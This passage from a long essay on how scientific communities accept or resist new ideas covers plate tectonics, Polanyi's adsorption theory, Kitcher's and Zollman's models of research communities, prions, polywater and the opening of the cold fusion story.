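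American geologists were the most hostile, and Oreskes disputes the usual explanation that Wegener had no mechanism. Geologists of the 1920s debated several mechanisms. Reginald Daly of Harvard proposed that continents slid downhill over a glassy layer. John Joly, in Ireland, thought that heat from radioactivity periodically melted the rock beneath the continents. Arthur Holmes, in Britain, suggested that slow currents of hot rock in the Earth's mantle carried the continents, which is close to the modern account. Many geologists read Holmes and thought he had found the cause, but American opposition continued.

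Oreskes attributes it to three commitments that American geologists had made before they heard of Wegener. One was that a good scientist should keep several hypotheses in play and let the observations decide. Wegener seemed to have picked his theory first and then looked for support. Another was that the present is the key to the past. Geologists inferred ancient climates from fossils by assuming that tropical animals had lived where the tropics are now, and moving continents would undermine that assumption.

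The third commitment was more technical. Geologists had established that mountains float, in the sense that a deficit of mass below them balances their weight. John Henry Pratt had explained this by density and George Airy by thickness. On Pratt's account, every column of rock down to some fixed depth has the same mass, so a higher column must be made of lighter rock:

density × (fixed depth + height) = constant

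On Pratt's account, if the fixed depth is 100 km, a plateau 3 km high needs rock beneath it about 3% less dense than the rock under land at sea level. On Airy's account, the density is the same everywhere and high ground has deep roots. The American geodesists John Hayford and William Bowie used Pratt's version to predict gravity across the United States with great precision. Drifting continents would crumple and thicken the crust, and Airy's version allows this but Pratt's does not. The Americans kept the model that had worked very well for them instead of accepting a foreign meteorologist's theory of drift.

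In Bayesian terms, American geologists had a respectable reason for their low prior on drift. They also had less contact with the best evidence. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* notes that few North American geologists worked in the southern hemisphere, where the glacial deposits were, and *What kind of revolution occurred in geology* adds that Wegener's early supporters came almost entirely from there. Drift also addressed a question that most American geologists had not been asking. *The Anna Karenina principle* (2011) treats relevance as a general condition for success in science, since colleagues take up an idea mainly when it bears on a discussion they are already having.

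Some of the resistance to drift was less reasonable. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow strips of land like the isthmus of Panama had once joined the continents and later sunk. The only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were meant to explain. Americans widely accepted the idea anyway, and the fossil argument for drift lost its force. When the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a full survey of the evidence for drift in 1937, few North Americans took notice.

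### New measurements

The debate reopened in the 1950s because British physicists had built a more sensitive magnetometer. Cooling lava takes on a weak magnetisation in the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which dips more steeply towards the poles. An old rock therefore preserves the latitude at which it formed. If the field has always resembled that of a bar magnet lined up with the Earth's axis, then

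tan(angle of dip) = 2 × tan(latitude)

and a rock whose magnetisation dips at 49° formed 30° from the equator, wherever it is now. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a review of how historians and philosophers have explained the episode, describes what followed. Patrick Blackett's group in London calculated that India had moved 7,000 km north in 80 million years. That is about 9 cm a year, and Oreskes gives 3 to 10 cm a year as the average speed of plates.

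Keith Runcorn, who led a rival group, at first thought that the poles had moved and the continents had stayed put. If so, rocks of the same age on every continent should point to the same ancient pole. His group traced the pole's path separately from European and North American rocks, and the two paths differed by a consistent amount. The paths would line up if Europe and North America had once been joined. His own group's data persuaded Runcorn that the continents had moved.

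Few geologists followed him. Ursula Marvin, a geologist who wrote a history of the idea, thought most of her colleagues knew too little about rock magnetism to judge the results. Dan McKenzie, one of the founders of plate tectonics, thinks they were right to hold back. The argument depended on untested assumptions about the ancient field, and rock magnetism gives latitude but not longitude. He says long chains of reasoning are rarely correct in the earth sciences.

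Meanwhile ships with echo sounders were mapping the ocean floor. In 1952 Marie Tharp, at what is now Columbia University's Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory, found signs of a rift valley running down the middle of the Atlantic. According to Crow's *Faultlines in geology*, her colleague Bruce Heezen at first dismissed it. Surveys then showed that the mid-ocean ridges form one system about 60,000 km long. Nobody had yet found ocean-floor sediment older than the mid-Cretaceous, about 100 million years ago, though drilling later recovered some from the Jurassic. To explain these findings, Harry Hess of Princeton proposed in 1960 that hot rock rises at the ridges and becomes new sea floor, which spreads outwards and eventually sinks back into the Earth at the ocean trenches. In his account the moving rock carries the continents along, so they don't have to plough through the ocean floor.

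Hess's idea had a testable consequence. Geophysicists knew that the Earth's magnetic field had reversed many times, and that the sea floor carried parallel stripes of normally and reversely magnetised rock. In 1963 Frederick Vine and his supervisor Drummond Matthews proposed that the reversals had produced the stripes. If new rock forms at a ridge and moves away on both sides, it should record each reversal as matching stripes on either side of the ridge. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had the same idea independently, but *Nature* and the *Journal of Geophysical Research* both rejected his letters.

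If the sea floor moves away from the ridge at speed v, rock that formed at a reversal t years ago should now lie at a distance v × t on each side of the ridge. The table uses three illustrative reversal dates.

| Time since reversal | Distance at 1 cm a year | Distance at 4 cm a year | Distance relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 million years | 7 km | 28 km | 1.0 |
| 2.5 million years | 25 km | 100 km | 3.6 |
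| 3.4 million years | 34 km | 136 km | 4.9 |

The speed is unknown, but one stripe boundary is enough to determine it, and nothing else can be adjusted. Every other boundary must then fall in the right place, the proportions in the last column must hold whatever the speed, and the pattern on one side must mirror the pattern on the other.

Walter Pitman, also at Lamont, examined several magnetic profiles that ships had recorded across the ridge between the Pacific and Antarctica. One of them, Eltanin 19, was strikingly symmetrical. He showed it to the American Geophysical Union in April 1966, and the historian William Glen writes that it "overwhelmed the audience".

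The Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson made a second prediction. The ridges are broken into segments, offset from one another along fractures. Where two segments run north to south and the northern one lies farther west, a fault that had torn a continuous ridge apart would have moved the northern side west. If the sea floor is spreading, then between the two segments the northern side of the fracture moves east, away from its own ridge, and the southern side moves west. In November 1966 Lynn Sykes reported that earthquakes along the fractures showed the movement Wilson had predicted.

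In 1967 and 1968 McKenzie and Robert Parker, and separately Jason Morgan, supplied the geometry. The outer shell of the Earth consists of rigid plates, and any movement of a rigid plate on a sphere is a rotation about some axis. The speed at a given point is

speed = rate of rotation × Earth's radius × sin(angular distance from the axis)

so a few measurements along one boundary fix how fast the plates should be moving along the rest of it.

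### Who changed their minds, and when

American scientists' opinion changed within months. Marvin writes that most of them still believed that continents stay where they are until the winter of 1966, and that the reaction was well under way by the spring of 1967. Others give longer periods because they count from an earlier point. Trefil, a physicist writing for the American Physical Society, puts the change at less than five years from the first sea-floor data. *On the origin of continents*, in Works in Progress, gives ten years for the idea to go from fringe to fully accepted, "with nary a funeral in sight".

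The literature changed nearly as quickly. Lipps (1993), in *scientific and popular explanations / human evolution*, a message to a history-of-science mailing list, recalls that a student collected papers with "plate tectonics" in the title and found a handful from 1968 and several hundred from 1969. These figures are from memory, and the term was new, so the jump partly measures the spread of a phrase. Stewart, Hagstrom and Small (1981), in *The Breakup and Dispersion of a New Conceptual "Continent"*, more carefully counted which papers later authors cited together. The founding papers of plate tectonics formed a tight cluster in 1970. By 1973 and 1975 that cluster was dispersing, and new ones had formed around topics such as volcanic hot spots. Geoscientists seem to have moved from arguing about the theory to using it.

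Neither count separates scientists who changed their minds from those who newly entered the field, but Messeri's study does. He followed 96 North American earth scientists who were already doing relevant research in the 1960s and early 1970s, and used their publications to date when each began to assume in their work that continents move. The few who had done so by 1963 were on average nineteen years further into their careers than the colleagues who had not. Those who adopted the idea in 1964 were twenty-three years further on. The gap began to narrow in 1966, when opinion in the field was shifting, and then reversed, with younger scientists adopting the idea sooner.

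Messeri explains this by risk. While most of a field thinks an idea disreputable, supporting it can damage a career, and senior people are best able to withstand the damage. Once the idea is respectable, the risk is gone, and the young take it up faster because they have less invested in the alternative. He found the same sequence in a study by H. Gilman McCann of the switch to Lavoisier's oxygen theory. The first French converts, in the 1770s, were middle-aged men close to Lavoisier. Younger chemists overtook older ones only after 1785, when the theory was gaining acceptance. These opposite age effects would partly cancel in a study that ignores timing, which may be one reason other studies found so little effect of age.

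The sample is small and entirely North American, and the data cover what the scientists worked on, not what they believed. Still, these were established scientists in the region most hostile to continental drift, and their work changed within their careers. The leading advocates were not young either. Hess was in his fifties when he proposed sea-floor spreading, and so was Wilson when he predicted how the fractures would move. Around 1960, Wilson was working on three rival theories at once, in which the Earth shrinks, the Earth expands, or currents in the mantle move the continents.

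For some people the change was sudden. Tanya Atwater, then near the start of her career, said the night McKenzie and Parker explained the geometry of plates to her was "like an explosion inside". Others never accepted plate tectonics, and not all of them were old. Harold Jeffreys, born in 1891, rejected moving continents all his life. Arthur Meyerhoff, an American petroleum geologist, was in his early forties when he co-wrote a well-known attack on plate tectonics in 1971. In *Drifting Continents and Colliding Paradigms*, Stewart (1990) could still point to a few geologists pursuing other models.

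### What made the evidence decisive

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory earns support from risky predictions, which would probably fail if the theory were false. Bayes' rule explains why, since a successful prediction that rival theories make unlikely produces a large likelihood ratio in the theory's favor.

Magnetic stripes on the sea floor show how large a likelihood ratio can be. Suppose a sceptic thinks that each stripe boundary has a one-in-four chance of matching its partner across the ridge by luck, and that the matches are independent. Five boundaries would then all match by luck in one profile out of 4⁵, or 1,024. If sea-floor spreading guarantees the match, the likelihood ratio is about 1,000, which would raise a sceptic's confidence in spreading from 1% to 91%. These numbers are invented, but the real profile had many more than five boundaries.

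However, Pitman had several profiles and Eltanin 19 was the best of them, so its match is weaker evidence than it would be if he had looked at only one. If he had looked at four, the chance of getting at least one such match by luck would be about 4 in 1,024. The ratio would drop to about 256, and the same sceptic would reach only 72%.

Agreement between separate measurements deals with that worry. Henry Frankel, a philosopher who wrote extensively on the drift debate, puts most weight on the dates of the magnetic reversals. Geophysicists had worked these out from the sea-floor stripes and by two entirely different methods, and all three gave the same pattern. Anyone who thought the continents were fixed had no reason to expect this agreement. Sykes's earthquake data added a test that did not involve magnetism.

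The new instruments produced new facts, and those facts were also easier to agree on. Oreskes, in a 1988 article, contrasts the evidence of the 1920s, which consisted of resemblances between rocks and fossils, with the measurements of the 1960s. Whether two sequences of rock are strikingly alike depends a good deal on who is looking, but even a geologist who knew nothing about magnetism could see that the two halves of the Eltanin 19 profile matched. Computer-checked AI proofs have a similar advantage, since a doubter doesn't need to follow the argument to know that it is valid.

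In her later summary, she instead says that the trouble in the 1920s was "not a lack of evidence" but a conflict with earlier commitments. The two accounts are compatible if commitments decide how much evidence a person requires. Rachel and Larry Laudan, philosophers of science who wrote about the episode, make a similar proposal. Some scientists apply stricter standards than others, so they disagree while a theory meets only the more lenient standards and reach consensus when it meets the strictest. On the Laudans' account, the strictest standard is the success of a surprising prediction. This would explain how the field could be divided for decades and then agree within a year without anyone changing their standards.

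Rachel Laudan also argues that sceptics had not been waiting for a mechanism. When geologists accepted plate tectonics, they could describe how the plates move but did not know what force moves them.

Richard Nunan, who analysed the case using Bayes' rule, objects to giving a fact extra weight because a theory predicted it before it was observed. He thinks a fact is good evidence for a theory if rival theories can't readily explain it, even if everyone already knew the fact. By that criterion some of the evidence from the 1950s was already good, which suggests that geologists should have changed their minds before 1966. McKenzie would answer that a long and uncertain argument has a small likelihood ratio even when its conclusion is right. The disagreement is about how reliable palaeomagnetism looked in 1959, and the people best placed to judge that, such as Runcorn, had already changed their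 minds.

### The forty years before

A defender of Planck's principle can answer that the quick conversions of 1966 came after a long wait. *Plate tectonics "holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change"* (Physics Today, 2013) describes a commentary from the same year in which Oreskes herself called the acceptance of plate tectonics a "slow convergence of ideas and evidence". A critic who was 40 at the 1928 symposium would have been 78 when Pitman showed his profile in 1966. Of the inter-war opponents, Bowie died in 1940, Schuchert in 1942 and Willis in 1949. Most of those who converted in the 1960s had never argued against Wegener. They had learned as students that he was wrong, and an opinion picked up in a lecture is presumably easier to drop than one defended in print.

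Deaths alone did not help continental drift, because they removed its supporters as well. Wegener died in 1930, Joly in 1933, du Toit in 1948 and Daly in 1957. Holmes died in 1965, a year before the theory's confirmation. Planck's principle implies that opinion should have moved towards Wegener as his opponents died. But by the 1940s he had very few followers, and the new generation was as sure as the old one that continents do not move. The deaths of his opponents may have made the final change easier, but it would not have happened without the measurements from the sea floor.

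A better argument for the other side is that specialists in rock magnetism, earthquakes and the ocean floor made those measurements, while the land geologists who had led the opposition contributed little. The US Office of Naval Research funded much of the work on the sea floor for military purposes. According to Works in Progress, geologists in Europe and its colonies found plate tectonics on purpose, and North American geophysicists then found it by accident. Robert Muir Wood, a historian of geology, goes further and describes a new science of the whole Earth displacing an old one that had prized the ability to name fossils and minerals.

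That resembles the star-death study, in which outsiders wrote the influential new papers. But here newcomers did not have to wait for an eminent scientist to die, because hardly anyone had been able to study the ocean floor and no eminent geologist dominated the topic. So entry and conversion both played a part, as newcomers produced the evidence and established scientists changed their minds because of it. A field that does not let newcomers in, or does not give them instruments, may never get the evidence that would persuade its members.

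Fashion may also have sped up the change. Marvin and the historian Homer LeGrand both described it as a bandwagon. Marvin thought geologists had changed their minds partly by ignoring difficult cases that opponents raised, and that the real test would come when they returned to those cases. Later evidence, including the ocean drilling described in EGU's *Plate Tectonics and Ocean Drilling*, showed that the converts were right, but those who joined in 1967 did not yet have all of it.

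Only part of the forty years should also be counted as delay, because, as Trefil points out, the theory geologists eventually accepted was not Wegener's. His version wrongly implied, for instance, that the average height of the continents increases over time. Continents do not plough through the sea floor, and the forces he proposed were inadequate, as his critics said. They were wrong that the continents had stayed still, but right about much of the rest of his theory.

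## The view that resistance protects science from error

Some scholars of science think that resistance like that of Wegener's critics usually does a field more good than harm. This can be true only if resistance hinders false claims more than true ones and doesn't delay acceptance of the true ones for too long.

### A chemist who defended his opponents

Between 1914 and 1916 Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian chemist who later turned to philosophy, worked out a theory of adsorption, the process by which gases collect on the surface of solids. He supposed that a solid attracts gas molecules from some distance away, so that the gas thickens near the surface into a layer several molecules deep. He also supposed that the pull at any given point is the same whatever the temperature and whatever other molecules are in between. The strength of the pull at the outer edge of the layer is then

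ε = RT ln(pₛ / p)

where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, p the pressure of the gas and pₛ the pressure at which it would condense into a liquid on its own. If he was right, plotting ε against the volume adsorbed should give the same curve at every temperature, so measurements at one temperature would predict the results at the others. They did so quite well.

Irving Langmuir, at General Electric in the United States, had a rival theory that Polanyi had not heard of. Langmuir thought that the forces holding a solid together also hold the gas, and that they barely reach beyond the surface, so the layer is one molecule thick. Physicists had recently learned that atoms consist of electric charges, and they knew of no electrical force that behaved as Polanyi's theory required. When Polanyi defended his theory in Berlin in 1921, Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber told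 him that he had disregarded what was known about the structure of matter. In 1930 Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain why neutral atoms attract one another, and this force was the kind Polanyi needed. Polanyi and London published the result together, but most chemists continued to ignore Polanyi's theory for years.

Polanyi (1963), in *The Potential Theory of Adsorption*, did not think his colleagues could have avoided the mistake. He argued that no scientist can check more than a small part of what others report, so research depends on a shared picture of how nature works. Experiments constantly contradict this picture, nearly always because of an error that nobody can identify. A community that stopped to investigate each one would do little else, so scientists have to presume that such evidence is wrong, even when they can't explain it. Polanyi did not even teach his theory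 to his own students at Manchester, because outside examiners helped to set their exams.

Elsewhere Polanyi gave an example of what the presumption guards against. In 1947 Robert Strutt, a respected British physicist, reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire release up to a hundred electronvolts each, far more than any chemical reaction does. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with Strutt's work, but none believed the result or thought the experiment worth repeating, and ignoring the report did physics no harm.

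Polanyi's own case supports his view for about fifteen years. Einstein and Haber relied on the best physics available, which was incomplete. After 1930 their objection no longer had any basis, so continued neglect of his theory did not protect chemists from error.

The sociologist Bernard Barber took a less forgiving view. In *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961), he complained that historians had studied opposition to science from churches and ideologues but had overlooked opposition from scientists. He collected cases and sorted them by cause. Some scientists resisted a discovery because it contradicted a theory they held, or because they distrusted the method, for instance because it used too much mathematics or too little. Others resisted because of religious belief, because the discoverer was obscure or came from another discipline, because they belonged to a rival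 school, or because they were old. In one of his stories, the British Association for the Advancement of Science turned down a paper by Lord Rayleigh, Robert Strutt's father, whose name had dropped off the manuscript, then accepted it on learning who had written it.

Some of the kinds of resistance on Barber's list could protect science from error, as Polanyi thought resistance does. A claim that conflicts with a well-tested theory is more likely to be wrong than one that doesn't, so resistance on that ground filters out errors. An author's reputation is also weak evidence of whether a claim is right. But the Association had read the paper before it knew the author, and it changed its verdict because of the name, although the arguments were the same.

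### Why some members should back the losing side

If everyone follows Polanyi's rule, nobody keeps working on the rejected idea, and nobody finds out if it was right. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks how a community should divide its members among rival ideas. He imagines that one day in 1787 an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier moved the evidence from 51–49 in favour of the phlogiston theory, which held that burning releases a substance, to 51–49 in favour of his own oxygen theory. If every chemist were perfectly rational, they would all change sides at once. A ruler who wanted the truth would want some of them to keep working on the phlogiston theory.

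Kitcher makes the point precisely with a story about chemists who want the structure of a molecule. They can use X-rays (method I) or build models by guesswork (method II), and all agree that method I is more promising. He supposes that the chance of success rises quickly with the first few people and then levels off:

chance that a method succeeds with n people = p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ)

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly adding people improves its chance of success. For simplicity, he assumes that the two methods never both succeed. The table applies his formula to an invented case with twenty chemists, k = 0.2, and p = 0.5 for method I and p = 0.3 for method II.

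| How the chemists choose | On method I | On method II | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the more promising method | 20 | 0 | 49% |
| A ruler assigns them as well as possible | 11 | 9 | 70% |
| Each tries to win a prize for the discovery | 14 | 6 | 68% |

The last row shows Kitcher's surprising result. If everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, a chemist's own chance is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. Ambitious chemists therefore leave the crowded method until nobody would gain by moving, and they end up close to the best division without intending to. In the same example, moving one person to method II is worthwhile even if its prospects are forty times worse than method I's, because the twentieth person on method I adds almost nothing.

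Ambition does not always help. When a method needs a critical mass of people before it yields anything, a chemist who switches alone gains nothing, so everyone may stay with the favoured method. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory head who can move a whole group of students to the new method at once. This is an argument for powerful leaders, although in the life sciences the deaths of such leaders opened up subfields.

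For rival theories his condition is stricter. A real division of the community beats putting everyone on the favourite when

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true, and p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. Having had everyone on the true theory from the start is worth u₁, and settling the question after a split is worth the smaller amount u₂. If p is 0.5 and u₂ is half of u₁, division pays when the probabilities are 60% and 40%, but not when they are 90% and 10%.

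Kitcher is glad that Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston in the 1790s and that du Toit kept defending continental drift in the 1930s, although he thinks Priestley was probably unreasonable. Kitcher's argument therefore protects lone dissenters as much as the last defenders of an old theory, while Polanyi's presumption protects only the established view. Kitcher's argument is also about what scientists work on, so a field could follow his advice even if nearly all its members believed the same thing.

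### Settling too soon

Kitcher's chemists all have the same information. Zollman, a philosopher who studies how scientists share results, showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that sharing can itself cause a mistake. He imagines four medical researchers who are unsure whether a new treatment is better than the old one. Each uses the treatment they think is better. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck each of the two trials of it gives a result that would be 1.5 times as likely if it were worse. All four researchers learn the results of both trials and update by Bayes' rule.

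| Researcher | Probability that the new treatment is better, before | Treatment tried | Probability after hearing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 |

Now nobody thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tries it again. Further work on the old treatment provides no information about the new one, so the error is permanent. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had not heard about C's trial, her probability would have been about 0.56, and she would have kept testing.

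Zollman then simulated larger groups. Option A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows it. Option B succeeds 50.1% of the time, but the researchers know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, each researcher tries the option they favour 1,000 times, sees the results of the researchers they are connected to, and updates that belief. A run ends when everyone has chosen A, after which no new information about B can arrive, or when everyone is almost certain that B is better.

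He compared three patterns of connection. In the cycle, each researcher sees only two neighbours. The wheel adds one central person connected to everybody. In the complete network, everybody sees everything. Over 10,000 runs of each, the cycle found the better option most often and the complete network least often. When all the researchers see the same unlucky batch of results, they can all give up on B together. In a cycle, only a few people see those results, and someone elsewhere keeps testing. However, when the complete network did reach the right answer, it got there much sooner.

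Stubbornness gives the same protection. When Zollman later gave his simulated researchers strong initial opinions, the well-connected groups no longer abandoned the better option too quickly. This is the closest the models come to supporting Polanyi's defence of resistance. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree, even after 10,000 rounds.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit of limited communication mostly disappeared. With ten researchers, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when option B succeeded 51% of the time, and to nothing at 52.5%. The benefit was also small in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's success rates, the complete network got the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the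 cycle in all of them, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle 1,977. Limited communication helps only when the group is small, the samples are small and the options are nearly equal.

Data are scarce in those situations, so it would be odd to respond by sharing less. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest setting a standard for how much evidence a theory needs before anyone accepts or drops it, or having some researchers keep testing the option that looks worse. In a related model, groups whose members often tested the worse-looking option did better when everyone was connected.

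Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now says that diversity of opinion has little value on easy problems and that the ways of preserving it can have drawbacks. Laboratory experiments give some support to the narrower claim that diversity helps on hard problems. In several, groups searching for the best solution to such a problem did better when members saw less of one another's work. Diversity also has to end, a point reflected in the title of one review, *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*.

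Real examples are harder to find. Zollman's example was peptic ulcer disease, which the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* usually causes. Researchers had suspected bacteria since the nineteenth century. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding none in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients, because he had used a stain that shows this bacterium poorly. On the usual account, his widely read study persuaded researchers to stop looking for bacteria for thirty years. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) examined 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers published from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term. The field had largely dropped the idea before Palmer published. Radomski and colleagues doubt that history contains a clean example of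 good communication leading a whole field astray, because wide circulation also exposes a bad study to more critics.

A community can also be slow to change its mind without anyone being stubborn or badly informed. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated sixteen chemists who weigh the phlogiston theory against the oxygen theory. For eighty rounds solids lose mass when burned, as the phlogiston theory predicts, and after that they gain mass. The chemists go through a period of doubt before they adopt the oxygen theory, because the new observations first have to outweigh the earlier ones.

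In another of their simulations, some chemists measured only the gas that burning takes up and others only the change in mass. The two groups told each other what each theory predicted, but the gas group went on favouring phlogiston until the other group also told them which theory it favoured. An important difference from history is that burning changed halfway through the simulated chemists' careers. Real burning did not change, but some of the real chemists' early evidence was misleading from the start.

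### Prions

The best test of whether resistance protects science is a case in which a claim that seemed to contradict molecular biology turned out to be right. Scrapie is a fatal brain disease of sheep, and Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease is a rare human disease of the same family. Injecting diseased brain tissue into a healthy animal transmits them, so for decades most researchers blamed a slow-acting virus. Every infectious agent they knew had genes made of a nucleic acid, either DNA or RNA, because it needed instructions for making more of itself.

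Tikvah Alper, a radiation biologist in London, was the first to doubt that a virus caused scrapie. Radiation disables a large set of genes more easily than a small one. The doses needed to inactivate scrapie implied that its agent was smaller than any known virus, and ultraviolet light at a wavelength that damages nucleic acids had little effect on it. In 1967 the mathematician John Griffith suggested three ways a protein might multiply without genes of its own. It might switch on an animal's gene for the same protein, provoke the immune system into making more of it, or, in a misshapen form, act as a template that makes normal copies take on its shape. The third is close to the present explanation. Griffith added that none of this would overturn the foundations of molecular biology.

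Scepticism was sensible in 1967, because nobody had isolated the agent, let alone shown that it was a protein. A small, well-protected virus could also have explained the radiation results.

Stanley Prusiner, a neurologist at the University of California, San Francisco, set out to purify the agent. His progress depended on a faster test. The older test took dozens of mice and about a year, but he could estimate the amount of agent in a sample in about two months from how soon a few injected hamsters fell ill. In 1982, in *Novel Proteinaceous Infectious Particles Cause Scrapie*, he reported that treatments that damage proteins reduced the agent's infectivity, while treatments that damage nucleic acids did not. He called the agent a prion. Later that year his group found a protein, now called PrP, that appeared in infected brains and resisted an enzyme that digests most proteins.

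Many virologists were hostile, and some objected that Prusiner had named the agent before anybody knew what it was. They also had a good scientific reason to doubt that it was protein alone, since his own paper left open the possibility that a small piece of nucleic acid was hidden inside a protein coat. Even purified samples contained something like 100,000 molecules of PrP per infectious dose, so a few virus particles could have gone unnoticed among them. In 1982 a well-informed person could reasonably have put the chance that the agent was protein alone well below 50%.

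By 1985, Charles Weissmann's group in Zurich, working with Prusiner, and Bruce Chesebro's group in Montana had separately found the instructions for PrP in a gene of the infected animal itself. The gene is as active in healthy brains as in infected ones. An agent made of PrP would need no genes, because its host would supply the protein. But this didn't explain why healthy animals, which also make PrP, don't fall ill. Prusiner proposed that the protein has two shapes, a normal one that the enzyme digests and an infectious one that resists it. Chesebro thought it at least as likely that a virus causes the disease and that misshapen PrP is part of the damage. The evidence available in 1985 was consistent with both explanations.

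The evidence began to favour Prusiner's hypothesis in 1989, when his group linked a mutation in the PrP gene to an inherited disease in the same group of brain diseases. Brain tissue from people with this disease can infect animals. Anyone who still blamed a virus now had to suppose that it was common and harmless except in people with the mutation.

In 1993 Weissmann's group injected scrapie into mice whose PrP gene they had removed. Ordinary mice all died within six months, but the mice without the gene were still free of symptoms after thirteen, and the agent did not multiply in them. Mice with one working copy of the gene instead of two were partially protected. These results ruled out the idea that PrP is only a by-product of the disease, but not the possibility of a virus that needs PrP to enter cells, as many viruses need a particular protein on the cell's surface. Doubt was still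 possible, but it depended on a virus that nobody had found despite years of searching.

The sceptics' best remaining argument was that scrapie has distinct strains. These produce different incubation times and patterns of brain damage in genetically identical mice, and they keep these differences when passed from one animal to the next. In every other infectious agent, such differences come from the agent's genes. Richard Bessen and Richard Marsh addressed the objection in the early 1990s with two strains of a related mink disease that they had passed to hamsters. The enzyme cut the misshapen PrP in different places in the two strains, which suggested that the protein had folded differently in each. In 1996 Prusiner's group showed that PrP from two human diseases left fragments of different sizes, and that the difference persisted when they passed the diseases to mice that all had the same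 PrP gene. The protein's shape apparently carried the information that researchers had expected to find in genes.

Prusiner won the Nobel Prize alone in 1997, while Chesebro and others still doubted him on reasonable grounds. That year, Corinne Lasmézas and colleagues in France reported injecting mice with the agent of mad cow disease and finding no detectable enzyme-resistant PrP in more than half of those that fell ill. Nobody had yet done the obvious test of making PrP in a laboratory, folding it into the infectious shape and using it to give an animal the disease.

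Several groups then did this test, each removing a weakness in the one before:

- In 2004 Prusiner's group made PrP in bacteria, which have no mammalian viruses, and folded it into fibres. These made mice ill, but the mice produced about sixteen times the normal amount of PrP, so critics could say that they might have fallen ill anyway.
- In 2005 Claudio Soto's group used misfolded PrP to convert normal PrP in a test tube, diluting the mixture again and again until none of the original infected material was likely to remain. The product infected ordinary hamsters, although the normal PrP came from brain tissue that could have contained something else.
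- In 2007 Surachai Supattapone's group produced infectious prions from purified PrP, the fats that came with it and synthetic RNA.
- In 2010 Jiyan Ma's group combined PrP from bacteria with a synthetic fat and RNA, and gave ordinary mice the disease.
- In 2012 Supattapone's group showed that a single kind of fat was enough to help PrP form infectious prions, with no nucleic acid present.

Few researchers now doubt the main claim. The best-known exception is Laura Manuelidis of Yale, who argues that the agent is a virus and that misshapen PrP is a response to it. She has reported virus-like particles in infected cells, and in 2016 she and a colleague reported that enzymes that digest nucleic acids removed about 99% of the infectivity from their samples. But nobody has identified genes from such a virus. In 2005 a search by Prusiner's group ruled out pieces of nucleic acid longer than about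 25 units, and shorter pieces cannot hold a gene. Her view also requires that a virus contaminated each of the laboratory-made prions. Contamination was a fair worry about any one experiment, but it is much less plausible for all of them.

Given what people knew at each date, disbelief in the prion account was reasonable in 1982 and doubt was reasonable until the late 1990s, but little of the doubt since about 2010 has been reasonable. The resistance harmed Prusiner's career. In the late 1970s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute ended his funding, and his university told him that he would not get tenure, though it later changed its mind. The resistance also did some good, because the doubters' objections largely determined which experiments came next. Chesebro's group found one of the central facts of the prion account while looking for evidence of a virus. This case supports resistance better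 than Polanyi's story does, but the sceptics who helped were the ones who ran experiments, and under Polanyi's rule they would have ignored the claim.

### Polywater and cold fusion

Scientists have also rushed to study surprising claims that were false, such as the discovery of polywater, a supposed new form of water. In 1962 Nikolai Fedyakin, a Soviet chemist, condensed water vapour in very thin glass tubes. The liquid seemed denser and thicker than ordinary water, boiled at a much higher temperature and froze at a much lower one. Boris Deryagin, a leading physical chemist in Moscow, took over the research and described it in Britain in 1966. In June 1969 Ellis Lippincott and colleagues published an infrared spectrum in *Science* that matched no known substance, and proposed that the water molecules had joined into a polymer.

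Bruce Bennion and Laurence Neuton (1976), in *The Epidemiology of Research on "Anomalous Water"*, counted publications on polywater and treated them like cases of an infectious disease. Only a few appeared each year for most of the 1960s. The number then rose sharply to a peak in 1970 and fell almost to nothing by 1974, with several hundred in all. One scientist warned in *Nature* that if polywater escaped, it might turn the oceans into more polywater.

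There was a good general argument against polywater from the start. If it were more stable than water, ordinary water should have been turning into it for billions of years. The physicist Richard Feynman is supposed to have said that some animal would have evolved to live by drinking water and excreting polywater. But this argument did not identify the mistake. Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto of Bell Laboratories did that in 1970, when they found that their samples were full of sodium and other impurities. Rousseau later showed that the infrared spectrum of his own sweat looked much like polywater's. Deryagin accepted in 1973 that impurities explained the results. Settling the matter took about four years after Western chemists joined in, partly because the tubes produced so little material that it was hard to analyze chemically.

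The cold fusion episode went faster. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had fused atomic nuclei at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and their palladium electrode had given off more heat than they could explain by chemical reactions.

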